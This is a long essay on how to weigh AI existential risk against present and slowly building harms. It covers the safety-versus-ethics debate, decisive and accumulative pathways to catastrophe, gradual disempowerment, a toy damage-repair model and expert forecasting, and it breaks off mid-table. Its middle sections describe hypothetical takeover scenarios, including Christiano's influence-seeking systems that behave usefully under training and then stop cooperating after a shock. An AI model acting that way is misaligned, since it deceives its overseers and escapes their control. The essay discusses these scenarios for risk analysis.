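# Weighing existential risk from AI against present and slowly building harms

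## What is being weighed against what

Artificial intelligence already harms some people, and it may be changing institutions in ways that will do damage later. Some of the scientists who built the field also believe it could lead to a disaster from which humanity would not recover. Governments, charitable funders and AI companies have limited money and attention for these problems, and researchers have argued for about a decade over how to divide both. The camp usually called AI safety gives most weight to a possible catastrophe, while the AI ethics camp gives most weight to harm that people suffer now.

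An official with one budget might face three proposals. A biosecurity agency wants money for defences against a pandemic that somebody designs with the help of AI. A consumer charity wants to help people who have lost their savings to AI fraud, such as calls that use a cloned voice. A university wants to spend ten years studying how AI affects public trust. The charity can present victims and their bank statements, and the agency can describe a scenario that may never happen but could kill millions of people if it did. The university cannot name a victim or describe a particular day when the harm would occur, and it cannot promise to know after ten years whether AI was to blame.

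The debate usually weighs catastrophe later against harm now, and the university's proposal fits neither. Four terms are useful here. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. *Present harm* is harm from AI that identifiable people already suffer, such as fraud, a wrongful decision by a benefits office or a sexual deepfake. *Slow harm* is damage that builds up over years through many small effects, with no single event that marks it. *Catastrophic harm* is very large harm that need not be existential. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic, but humanity would still recover.

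### Three properties that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating "long-run", "hard to measure" and "existential" as one property. Each of them can occur without the others.

For a harm that is existential and nothing else, consider the warning that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. As Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, recorded, Christiano saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Three years is not the long run. Nor would anybody struggle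 to measure such a harm once it had happened; the difficulty lies in forecasting it, which is a different problem. (His 10% is also a figure for takeover and not for extinction, although he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.)

The carbon dioxide from a data centre does long-run harm that is fairly easy to measure. The operator can read the electricity use off a meter and work out the emissions. The resulting warming will outlast the building by centuries, but nobody expects data centres alone to cause human extinction. Any harm companion chatbots do to their users' friendships affects people alive today and threatens no one's survival, but it is harder to measure, because a researcher would first have to decide what a good friendship is.

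In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers who spoke of "near-term" and "long-term" issues were mixing four dimensions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree, and they can vary separately. Today's systems can have very long-lived effects, for example if unfair decisions by present software lead to lasting inequality. They suspected that the two-way split had led researchers to neglect issues between "immediate" and "very long-term", which include most slowly building harms.

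The labels are also out of date. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that many leading experts had come to expect the decisive breakthrough within the decade, and proposed that people stop calling it a long-term issue. Christiano's figure of three years is an even stronger reason to drop the term.

### How the two camps formed

The split is much older than ChatGPT. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traced it to the early decades of the field, when the mathematician I. J. Good warned that an "ultraintelligent" machine might improve itself and leave human intelligence far behind. When human-level AI failed to arrive, most researchers turned to narrow, useful systems, and many came to see talk of the far future as a threat to their respectability. The philosopher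 Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* revived the worry in 2014, around the time AI began to spread into medicine, cars and the courts. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in the *New York Times* that such worries distracted from the discrimination that software was already producing.

Baum called the sides "futurists" and "presentists", and noticed that they can start from the same principle. If all people count equally, racial bias in a tool that informs prison sentences is an outrage. But if that includes people not yet born, there may be so many of them that anything that affects their existence outweighs the bias. Counting future people equally leads to *longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the first priority.

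Baum hoped that everyone who cared about AI's effects on society would form a new alliance against indifference to those effects. Together they could promote better norms among AI researchers, technical work that makes any AI more beneficial, and policy that covers both near-term and long-term AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, likewise argued that it was a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected, but the dispute continued after both proposals.

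The debate became public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The leading AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention present harms, but in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate risks the world was already grappling with.

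### The distraction objection and the reply

Four AI researchers set out the objection at length in the magazine *Noema*. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, began from scarcity. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics have limited time, and people take cues from each other about what deserves attention. To make extinction a global priority is therefore to take something away from work on surveillance, biased decisions, cybersecurity and jobs. They added that the effect runs one way only: a focus on extinction may weaken efforts against known harms, but not the converse. (Researchers have since tried to test whether attention works like this.)

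They also thought extinction by a rogue AI very unlikely. AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and raw materials, so it could not do without humanity until the economy was fully automated. Each step towards such an economy would be visible and give people a chance to intervene. In their view, those who urge action anyway repeat Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because damnation is infinitely bad. The trouble comes from *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives is an expected loss of ten lives. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite too, and so greater than that of any problem with finite losses.

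This complaint is fair against arguments that rest on infinite stakes and tiny probabilities, but it does not apply to someone who thinks the probability is large. At Christiano's 10% for a single year, an official who cared only about people now living would still want to act. Most of the essay's case therefore depends on its claim that extinction is very unlikely and would give ample warning. Its conclusion is milder than its title. Richards and colleagues wanted research on existential risk to continue, and denied only that the risk ranks with pandemics and nuclear war.

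Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had helped draft the statement and collect signatures, answered the charge of distraction in *TIME* that August. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) called the choice a false dichotomy because present and future harms have common causes. Designers do not know how to make AI systems behave reliably as intended, and competition rewards companies that deploy them too early. In one of their examples, a health system's algorithm was supposed to allocate care by need but measured need by past spending. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the algorithm discriminated against them. In the Netherlands, the tax authority relied on AI risk profiles, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, and pushed them into poverty by demanding money back. Brauner and Chan proposed four remedies that would serve both camps: public oversight of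 computing power and data, independent audits of AI companies, human control over critical decisions, and a shift of spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its social effects.

The reply works better for laws than for budgets. One audit regime might catch both a biased benefits system and a model that evades human control. But money spent on a vaccine stockpile does not help a pensioner who has lost her savings, so the official with three proposals still has to choose among them. Brauner and Chan themselves acknowledged that work on the two problems sometimes differs.

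In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) more practically recommended placing each AI risk on a grid of likelihood against impact and responding in proportion. They observed that companies deal with very different risks all the time. A chemical manufacturer plans for both a spill next week and the end of its business model, without treating either as a distraction. Their example from public services includes three risks: bias in decisions now, a gradual loss of control over water and electricity networks that come to rely on AI, and a runaway system that attacks people through those networks.

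Sætra and Danaher did not expect everyone to agree to fill in the grid. Some critics, among them the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, regard talk of existential risk as a political move by powerful people, and think that filling in the grid together would concede too much. Sætra and Danaher took this objection seriously enough to ask for a distinction between the size of a risk and the politics of discussing it.

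### Where the dispute stands now

The debate continues. In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) that people should of course worry about the apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries about things that were already going to happen, starting with jobs (*AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, has developed the criticism furthest. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they take long-term risks seriously and reject only an exclusive focus on hypothetical human-level or superhuman AI. They objected that even a 1% chance of existential catastrophe, multiplied by practically endless future generations, will always outweigh any violation of rights today. The 1%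 comes from expert opinion and cannot be checked the way anyone can check the odds of a coin by tossing it. They also suspected that forecasters prefer short causal chains and so overlook a slower route to existential collapse, in which human rights violations erode democracy until society cannot cope with any large threat. They define longtermism only by its strong form, though they accept the more modest claim that future people matter.

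Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, went further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accusing AI executives of stoking fear of future disaster to escape regulation of present harm. His evidence is mostly about timing. The open letters of 2023 appeared while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and European leaders soon adopted their language. The timing is suggestive but cannot establish a motive, and Brauner and Chan had already noted that most signatories of the extinction statement were academics outside the industry.

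AI ethics has critics too, and *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) records their doubts about whether anyone can carry out the field's recommendations. The paper attributes the divide to safety researchers seeing a problem of control and ethics researchers seeing one of justice. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the two literatures and finds that they differ in content. Bias, fairness and management by algorithm are among the distinctive subjects of ethics papers, while methods for inspecting the inside of a model appear largely in safety papers.

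Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) found in *Why They Disagree* that the disagreement between the camps is not simply one of values. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a technology interview programme, had said about AI between 2018 and 2026. They then paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one, making over 9,000 pairs, and looked for the first premise on which the two disagree.

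| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from the mix of premises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (how things work) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast (what will happen) | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual (what is true now) | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative (what is good or bad) | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people will get a second chance if it fails.

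The finding is useful because evidence can in principle narrow disagreements about causes and forecasts. But it does not settle the official's problem, because podcast guests are an unusual sample and the pairs mostly dispute whether a risk is real, whereas the official has to rank several real ones. In the arguments about jobs, Truong and colleagues found that values accounted for an even smaller share of root disagreements, 6.7%, while forecasts made up nearly half. Individual pairs can differ from that pattern. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect jobs to disappear, and they disagree partly over what society owes the people who lose from a change that is good on average. The arguments about companion chatbots were the only ones in which values, and the question of what counts as a genuine relationship, divided the speakers more often than the mix of premises would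 predict, and that sample was too small for the difference to be statistically reliable.

### The order of the work

The official can take the task in six steps, and the remaining terms belong to them.

An *acute harm* happens in a recognisable event with a date and a place, such as a pandemic. Other harms, such as a loss of trust, build slowly. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who signed the 2023 statement, has argued that existential catastrophe can happen in either way. On a *decisive pathway*, one abrupt, large-scale event causes it. On an *accumulative pathway*, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes collapse.

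Next the official has to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. Forecasters define catastrophe differently, some as extinction and others as a certain number of deaths or as loss of control, so a percentage means little unless the forecaster's definition is given.

Harms that are already happening or building up need to be measured instead, and the main difficulty is *attribution*, which means showing that AI, and not something else, caused a change. The charity can often show this for a single fraud, but the university may not be able to show it for a change in trust, which rises and falls for many reasons.

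To compare the results, the official needs common units and a way to weigh future harms and benefits against present ones. A *discount rate* is the percentage by which a harm or benefit counts for less with each year of delay. At 3% a year, a harm fifty years away counts for less than a quarter of the same harm today, so the choice of rate can decide the comparison before any evidence is considered.

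How to divide the budget then depends on the *marginal return*, the good done by the next unit of money or effort, not on the size of the whole problem. The next million may do less good on an enormous problem that already has many funders than on a smaller one that has none.

Last, the official should check the result for known errors. One is letting the news decide which harms get weight. Slow harms seldom produce a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Another is assuming that existing rules cover everything. A *frontier safety framework*, for example, is a company's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. It would not cover a gradual loss of public trust, because that is not a capability of any one model.

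## Sorting AI harms by how they unfold

The official starts with a list of harms, and sorting them under the wrong headings can decide their ranking before they are compared. Suppose the headings are "now" and "later". Cloned-voice fraud goes under "now" and an AI takeover under "later", even though Christiano saw a high risk of takeover within three years. A loss of public trust belongs under both. It may already have begun, but most of the damage would come later, and nobody could name the day it happened. The official would have to either count only the damage visible today or group the whole harm with the speculative ones.

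Sorting by size is also harder for slow harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes local, catastrophic and existential risks, and calls a risk catastrophic when it affects, but does not necessarily kill, about a tenth of the world's population over a wide area. That scale works for a pandemic, but to place a slow harm on it, the official would need to know how large the harm will eventually become, which is what people disagree about.

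Questions about how a harm unfolds are easier to answer early. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes several, such as whether anyone intends the harm, whether one AI agent or many cause it, and whether effects are proportional to causes. Three questions are enough for dividing a budget: how fast the damage occurs, whether people can undo it, and whether its effects accumulate.

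In the table, effects "add up" when earlier instances make later ones worse. Each convincing fake recording, for example, may make people slower to believe a genuine one. This is stronger than saying that the total grows. A thousand frauds cause more loss than one, but the last victim would have lost just as much if the first 999 frauds had not happened.

| Harm | How fast? | Can people undo it? | Do earlier instances make later ones worse? |
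|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks a pensioner out of her savings | Hours | Partly, if the bank refunds her | Hardly |
| A tax office wrongly accuses families of fraud | Months to years | The money, yes; the years in poverty, no | Somewhat, as debts pile up |
| An engineered virus kills millions | Weeks to months | Society recovers; the dead do not | One release is enough |
| AI systems seize control from people | Unknown, possibly very fast | No | One success is enough |
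| People stop believing recordings, news and official figures | Years | Perhaps, slowly | Yes |
| AI replaces most human workers | Years to decades | More easily early than late | Yes, as workers lose income and bargaining power |

Readers may dispute individual entries, but the table does not rank the harms by severity. Speed is a poor guide to how bad a harm is. In the "flash crash" of 2010, as Grey and Segerie recount, trading algorithms reacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars in market value within minutes, after which people stepped in and restored stability. The harms in the last two rows unfold much more slowly and could be much harder to reverse. Whether such harms could become existential is a separate question, and Kasirzadeh's work is the main attempt to show that they could.

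### Two pathways to an existential catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sets out two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, might cause "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's capacity to absorb shocks, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

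She took four stages from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another: an initial perturbation, its spread through a network, its amplification, and a critical transition in which the whole system changes state. Both hypotheses include all four stages, but in different ways.

Her example of a decisive risk is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. The superintelligence is the perturbation. Its effects spread everywhere because it can reach finance, factories and power grids. Every computer it seizes makes it better at seizing the next one, and no opposing force grows with it. The transition comes when people can no longer stop it.

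The accumulative pathway involves many local perturbations, such as a bug in one model or a trading error. These spread along particular links, for instance to other systems that rely on the faulty model. They can be amplified when one AI's mistaken output becomes another's input, or when a disturbance feeds back on itself. In Kasirzadeh's political example, a government steps up surveillance, meets resistance, and responds with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions with every round. At the transition, a small push has a large effect, as when a glass withstands rising pressure and then shatters.

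Much of the literature excluded this second pathway by definition. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, wrote that he understood a catastrophe as a single decisive event and excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum". That definition rules out an accumulative catastrophe, which consists entirely of a combination of events, before anyone looks at the evidence. Ord did recognize gradual dangers. He contrasted nuclear war, which could come suddenly, with climate change, which is continuous and arises from everyone's small choices. One could also make his definition cover accumulative catastrophes by treating the final collapse as the decisive event. But officials would then focus on preventing that collapse rather than on the process that had led to it over decades, and the definition would still exclude processes that have no final collapse.

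### The storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrated the hypothesis with a scenario called the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Researchers usually classify these as social or ethical risks. In the scenario, all of them have grown worse together by 2040.

AI assistants adapt propaganda to each listener, and fakes are so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories with little expertise can design pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split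 into an American and a Chinese bloc with separate technologies. (Kasirzadeh stipulated these figures for the story. They are not forecasts.)

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Because of earlier disinformation, they distrust the authorities trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail in conditions they weren't designed for. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

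The scenario shows well how one failure can make the next one worse. Its weakest step is the last, from worldwide disorder to a collapse that nobody ever repairs. Kasirzadeh considered the objection that humanity carried on after earlier civilisations collapsed. She replied that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse would spread, but not why the survivors would fail to rebuild, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. The scenario therefore makes a better case for a slow route to catastrophe than to existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh allowed for this weaker reading, under which the accumulated risk is only catastrophic.

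### Chasing the wrong measure, and no longer needing people

Two other accounts describe a slow loss of control but attribute it to different causes. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) traces it to the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. A campaign can learn by trial and error what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap by making people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure.

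Society then pursues measurable substitutes for what it values, in the scenario Christiano called going out "with a whimper". A police force whose AI minimises complaints may at first prevent crime, and later suppress the complaints. Companies maximise profit, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice and choose better measures. But as the system becomes too complex for them to understand, they have to leave that job to AI too, which again pursues something measurable. People may be getting richer throughout, so experts disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong.

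Christiano's second story ends "with a bang". Training keeps the AI systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, so training may select for such systems without anyone intending it. They behave usefully as long as that serves their goals. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack strikes a society that has come to depend on automation, many systems fail together, and the influence-seeking ones stop cooperating. Grey and Segerie equate the bang with the decisive pathway and the whimper with the accumulative one. These match only loosely, because the bang also follows a long build-up of dependence and needs a shock to set it off, much as MISTER does, while the whimper needs no shock.

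Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) asked in *Gradual Disempowerment* why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues thought a larger part may be that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of economic output, and wages have made up about 60% of output for over a century. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the soldiers and officials might refuse an order. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers, which limits how many of them it can kill.

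If AI does the work, all these ties weaken together. Some governments funded by oil revenue already show this pattern, since they depend less on their citizens and have less need to listen to them. This can happen without any AI misbehaving, because companies and countries that keep people in charge lose to competitors that don't.

The natural defence is to use one institution to correct another, for instance by having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argued that citizens would then depend on the state just when it had stopped depending on them. They distinguished relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their say over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure necessities such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

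The accounts differ most over what would prevent the harm. Christiano described what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want, so solving that technical problem would remove most of the danger he had in mind. It would not prevent the harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because they expect institutions to drift even if every AI follows its instructions. In MISTER, much of the damage comes from AI that does exactly what criminals and governments ask of it. Kasirzadeh's pathway also ends in a trigger, so stronger power grids would help there, but they would not stop gradual disempowerment, which has no trigger.

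### A toy model of damage and repair

All three accounts depend on a race between damage and repair, and a small model makes the race easier to see. None of its numbers comes from data. Suppose AI adds 4 units of damage to a society every year. Courts, journalists, regulators and voters repair a fixed share *r* of the damage that existed when the year began:

damage next year = damage this year + 4 − *r* × damage this year

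Damage stops growing at 4/*r*, where repair equals the inflow. With 10% repair it levels off at 40, and with 5% it rises toward 80. Suppose also that the society collapses if damage passes 50.

| Year | Damage at 10% repair | Damage at 5% repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.4 | 18.1 |
| 10 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 | 35.1 | 51.3 |
| 40 | 39.4 | 69.7 |

With 5% repair, the society crosses the threshold in year 20. Yet after five years, any realistic measurement error would hide the difference between the two societies. An official who waited for a clear gap would lose much of the time available to close it.

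In the model, a modest cut in yearly damage may also only postpone the problem. If the society with 5% repair cuts its yearly damage by a fifth, from 4 to 3.2, its accumulated damage still rises toward 64 and crosses the threshold of 50 in year 30. To stay below the threshold permanently, it has to cut yearly damage to 2.5, or raise repair to 8% if yearly damage stays at 4.

Halving the flow and doubling the repair share lead to the same final level, but they help at different times. Halving the flow saves 2 units a year however much damage there is. Raising repair from 5% to 10% removes an extra 5% of the existing damage each year, which is more than 2 units only when damage is above 40. So a society with little damage gains more at first from cutting the flow, for example through rules on companion chatbots or political deepfakes, while one with a lot of damage gains more from repair, through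 working courts and credible statistics.

The worst case is that a society loses its ability to repair damage. If the society whose damage has levelled off at 40 and looks stable begins repairing only 5% of its damage each year instead of 10%, it crosses the threshold six years later, even though AI does no more damage each year than before. AI may therefore do more harm by weakening the press or the courts than through all the separate incidents they would have handled.

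### Whether societies adapt in time

People disagree about whether a fixed repair share is a generous assumption or a harsh one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objected that both Kasirzadeh, and Kulveit and colleagues, use only feedback that makes matters worse. People in their scenarios watch their society decline and do very little, whereas historically people have fought back. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also doubted that the decline would be uniform, since the European Union's stronger labour protections may help it absorb job losses better than the United States.

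In the model's terms, he argues that the share of damage repaired rises as damage grows. If that share starts at 5% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point for every unit of damage, damage now levels off at 43, below the threshold. Kulveit and colleagues in effect assume the reverse. If the share starts at 10% and falls by a tenth of a point for every unit of damage, damage never levels off, and it passes 50 in year 24. They disagree about whether damage prompts institutions to respond or makes them less able to, and the answer may differ from one institution to another.

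Jedlička somewhat overstated how passive the scenarios are. Kasirzadeh drew her accumulative curve as a zigzag to allow for partial recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues considered revolt, and expected governments with AI surveillance to prevent it. Jedlička's historical evidence is also mixed, because he noted that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. A revolt might not repair anything either, since some of the conflicts he foresees would be violent. He also conceded that pointing to the traps societies have escaped so far involves survivorship bias, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

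AI could speed up repair as well. In a discussion below Christiano's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that partial human control would not last. People with AI that served them fairly well would use it to build better AI and undo manipulation, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose control almost completely. Christiano agreed that, to an onlooker, the slow period could be quite brief, perhaps a year or so. On that view, the whimper hardly counts as a slow harm, and its warning signs would leave very little time for a ten-year research programme like the university's.

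At the optimistic end, *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides of the same title, Narayanan expected AI's transformative effects to take decades and judged preparation for catastrophic risks to be "on track". That pace matters because if damage arrives twice as fast, at 8 units a year, even the society with 10% repair crosses the threshold in year 10. Narayanan and Kapoor expect no such collapse but still want governments to spend on resilience, one of the few measures on which optimists and believers in the accumulative pathway can agree.

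### How much work the trigger does

A sceptic could say that the cyberattack alone destroys the world of 2040 and that the other harms do not cause the collapse. If so, the accumulative pathway is only the decisive one with a longer lead-up.

A fair test is whether the same trigger would have caused a collapse in a healthy society. Suppose a sudden shock adds 8 units of damage in the toy model. With 10% repair, damage never exceeds 40 without the shock, so the shock raises it to 48 at most and the society survives. With 5% repair, the same shock is fatal from year 15 onwards, so the build-up matters as much as the shock. A shock of 60 units would destroy both societies in their first year, so the build-up would be irrelevant.

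Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, uses financial crises as the model of an accumulative risk. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the system kept absorbing shocks and no failure led to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, a shock that banks would earlier have survived could make many of them fail. No single bank caused the crisis, and nobody had noticed or corrected the loss of resilience.

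MISTER does less well on this test. Kasirzadeh wrote that a "modest perturbation" could be enough once systems are fragile, but a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest and might be a catastrophe in any society. The pathogens in her scenario could also kill on a huge scale even without distrust or unemployment. A more convincing version would begin with something societies routinely survive today, such as a regional blackout or a disputed election.

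The pathways differ only in degree. Grey and Segerie pointed out that vulnerability also builds up before decisive failures, even though those have a clear triggering event. The more this earlier damage contributes to a catastrophe, the more the official should spend on resilience before the event, and the less on guarding against one particular trigger.

### Whether evidence could refute it

One could also object that no evidence could count against the hypothesis. A quiet decade would fit it, because resilience could be declining unnoticed, and so would a turbulent one, because it could be the start of the collapse. Kasirzadeh addressed a related objection, that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replied that its complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and shows where monitoring is needed. Her reply is a good reason to study the hypothesis,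 but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is true. She left the main tests, including computer simulations and ways of finding the critical thresholds, to later research.

A testable version of the hypothesis would have to name one system and one measurement. Recovery time is a promising measurement. In the toy model, half of the extra damage from a shock is repaired in about seven years at 10% repair and about fourteen at 5%. So a researcher who cannot measure the total damage may still be able to measure how long a society takes to recover from a comparable shock, for instance how long confidence in elections takes to return after a hoax. If recovery did not slow through years of heavy AI use, that would be evidence against the hypothesis for that system. If it did slow, the researcher would still have to show that AI was the cause.

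Central banks already do something similar in the stress tests that Vredenburgh recommended as a model. They work out what a sudden shock would do to a bank and whether it could still meet its obligations. Nobody yet has an equivalent test for trust or for the courts, but the official could pay somebody to develop one. The university's proposal would be stronger if it promised such a test instead of a general study of trust.

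Gradual disempowerment makes a more definite prediction than MISTER, namely that governments will respond less to citizens as they need them less. Kulveit and colleagues suggested tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. These figures would show whether AI is displacing people, but not whether the displacement is permanent, which it would have to be to count as an existential harm.

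Some writers have adopted the idea without that last claim. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term for risks that grow through repeated use of AI and feedback between users and systems. It presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that the process occurs in every system. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) stays closer to Kasirzadeh. It connects falling shared prosperity, poorer learning and unequal access to AI with polarisation, and polarisation with "catastrophic transitions". An official can accept the weaker claim, that small harms can build up into a very large one, without deciding whether any of them threatens humanity's survival.

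### What changes if some risks accumulate

Vredenburgh used the distinction to criticise a list, suggested by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, of four ways humanity might survive powerful AI: technical limits stop AI from becoming dangerous, people ban it, its goals turn out to be compatible with human survival, or safety measures work perfectly. She objected that technical limits would not end accumulative risk. Even if AI never improved again, companies and governments could keep building it into more systems, and the connections between those systems could keep making society more fragile.

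She also doubted that an AI accident would shock the public into supporting a ban, as a nuclear accident might. A system that is losing resilience may absorb every small accident until it reaches its tipping point, so the first accident bad enough to change minds may come too late. A regulator who left safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims as a means to an end.

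The precautionary principle, roughly the rule that decision-makers should avoid policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, is also harder to apply than it sounds. Vredenburgh, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, pointed out that the result depends on how many decisions one considers together. One hospital's scheduling tool brings a clear benefit and adds almost nothing to the risk, so the principle permits it, and the same is true of each tool that follows. Only someone who considers all the tools together would see a reason to stop, and the principle does not specify who should do this or how many decisions to include. She added that risks on the decisive pathway can build up in the same way, when each slightly more advanced AI system adds a little to the chance of extinction. An official who approves projects one at a time could therefore make a series of sensible decisions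 and still end up with a risk they would have rejected at the start.

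## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of past fires by the number of houses. Nobody can do that for an AI takeover, or for a pandemic that somebody designed with AI, because neither has happened. Any percentage that a biosecurity agency gives an official is therefore a person's judgement, and the official needs to know how that person reached it.

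### Where the figures come from

The simplest method is to survey experts, but it may take decades to find out whether they were right, and those who worry most about AI may be the most likely to reply. The wording of a question can also mislead. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the first report from its own expert panel because of how it had framed a question, according to a discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*. Some experts also put little trust in their own figures. Hinton has estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, but according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he cautioned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

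A *Delphi panel* is a survey in several rounds. After each round, members see the others' anonymous answers and reasons, and may change their own. Sharing reasons clears up misread questions, and anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the rest, but neither can correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

A *forecasting tournament* rewards accuracy across many questions, and the ones that resolve within a few years show who forecasts well. People with an exceptional record are called *superforecasters*. Most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). However, their record comes mainly from geopolitical questions, and no tournament could reward them for correctly forecasting human extinction.

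Another way to estimate the risk is to break one route to catastrophe into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 60% give about 5%, so two people who differ modestly on every step will reach totals more than fivefold apart. They can at least see which steps they disagree about. But the result covers only one route, and other routes would add to the total risk.

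### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi panel to compare 24 AI risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which were held between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI whose decisions are hard to explain.

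Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. Someone who put 20 points on the top level was giving a 20% chance of catastrophe. The scale described the levels in ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
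| Minor | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
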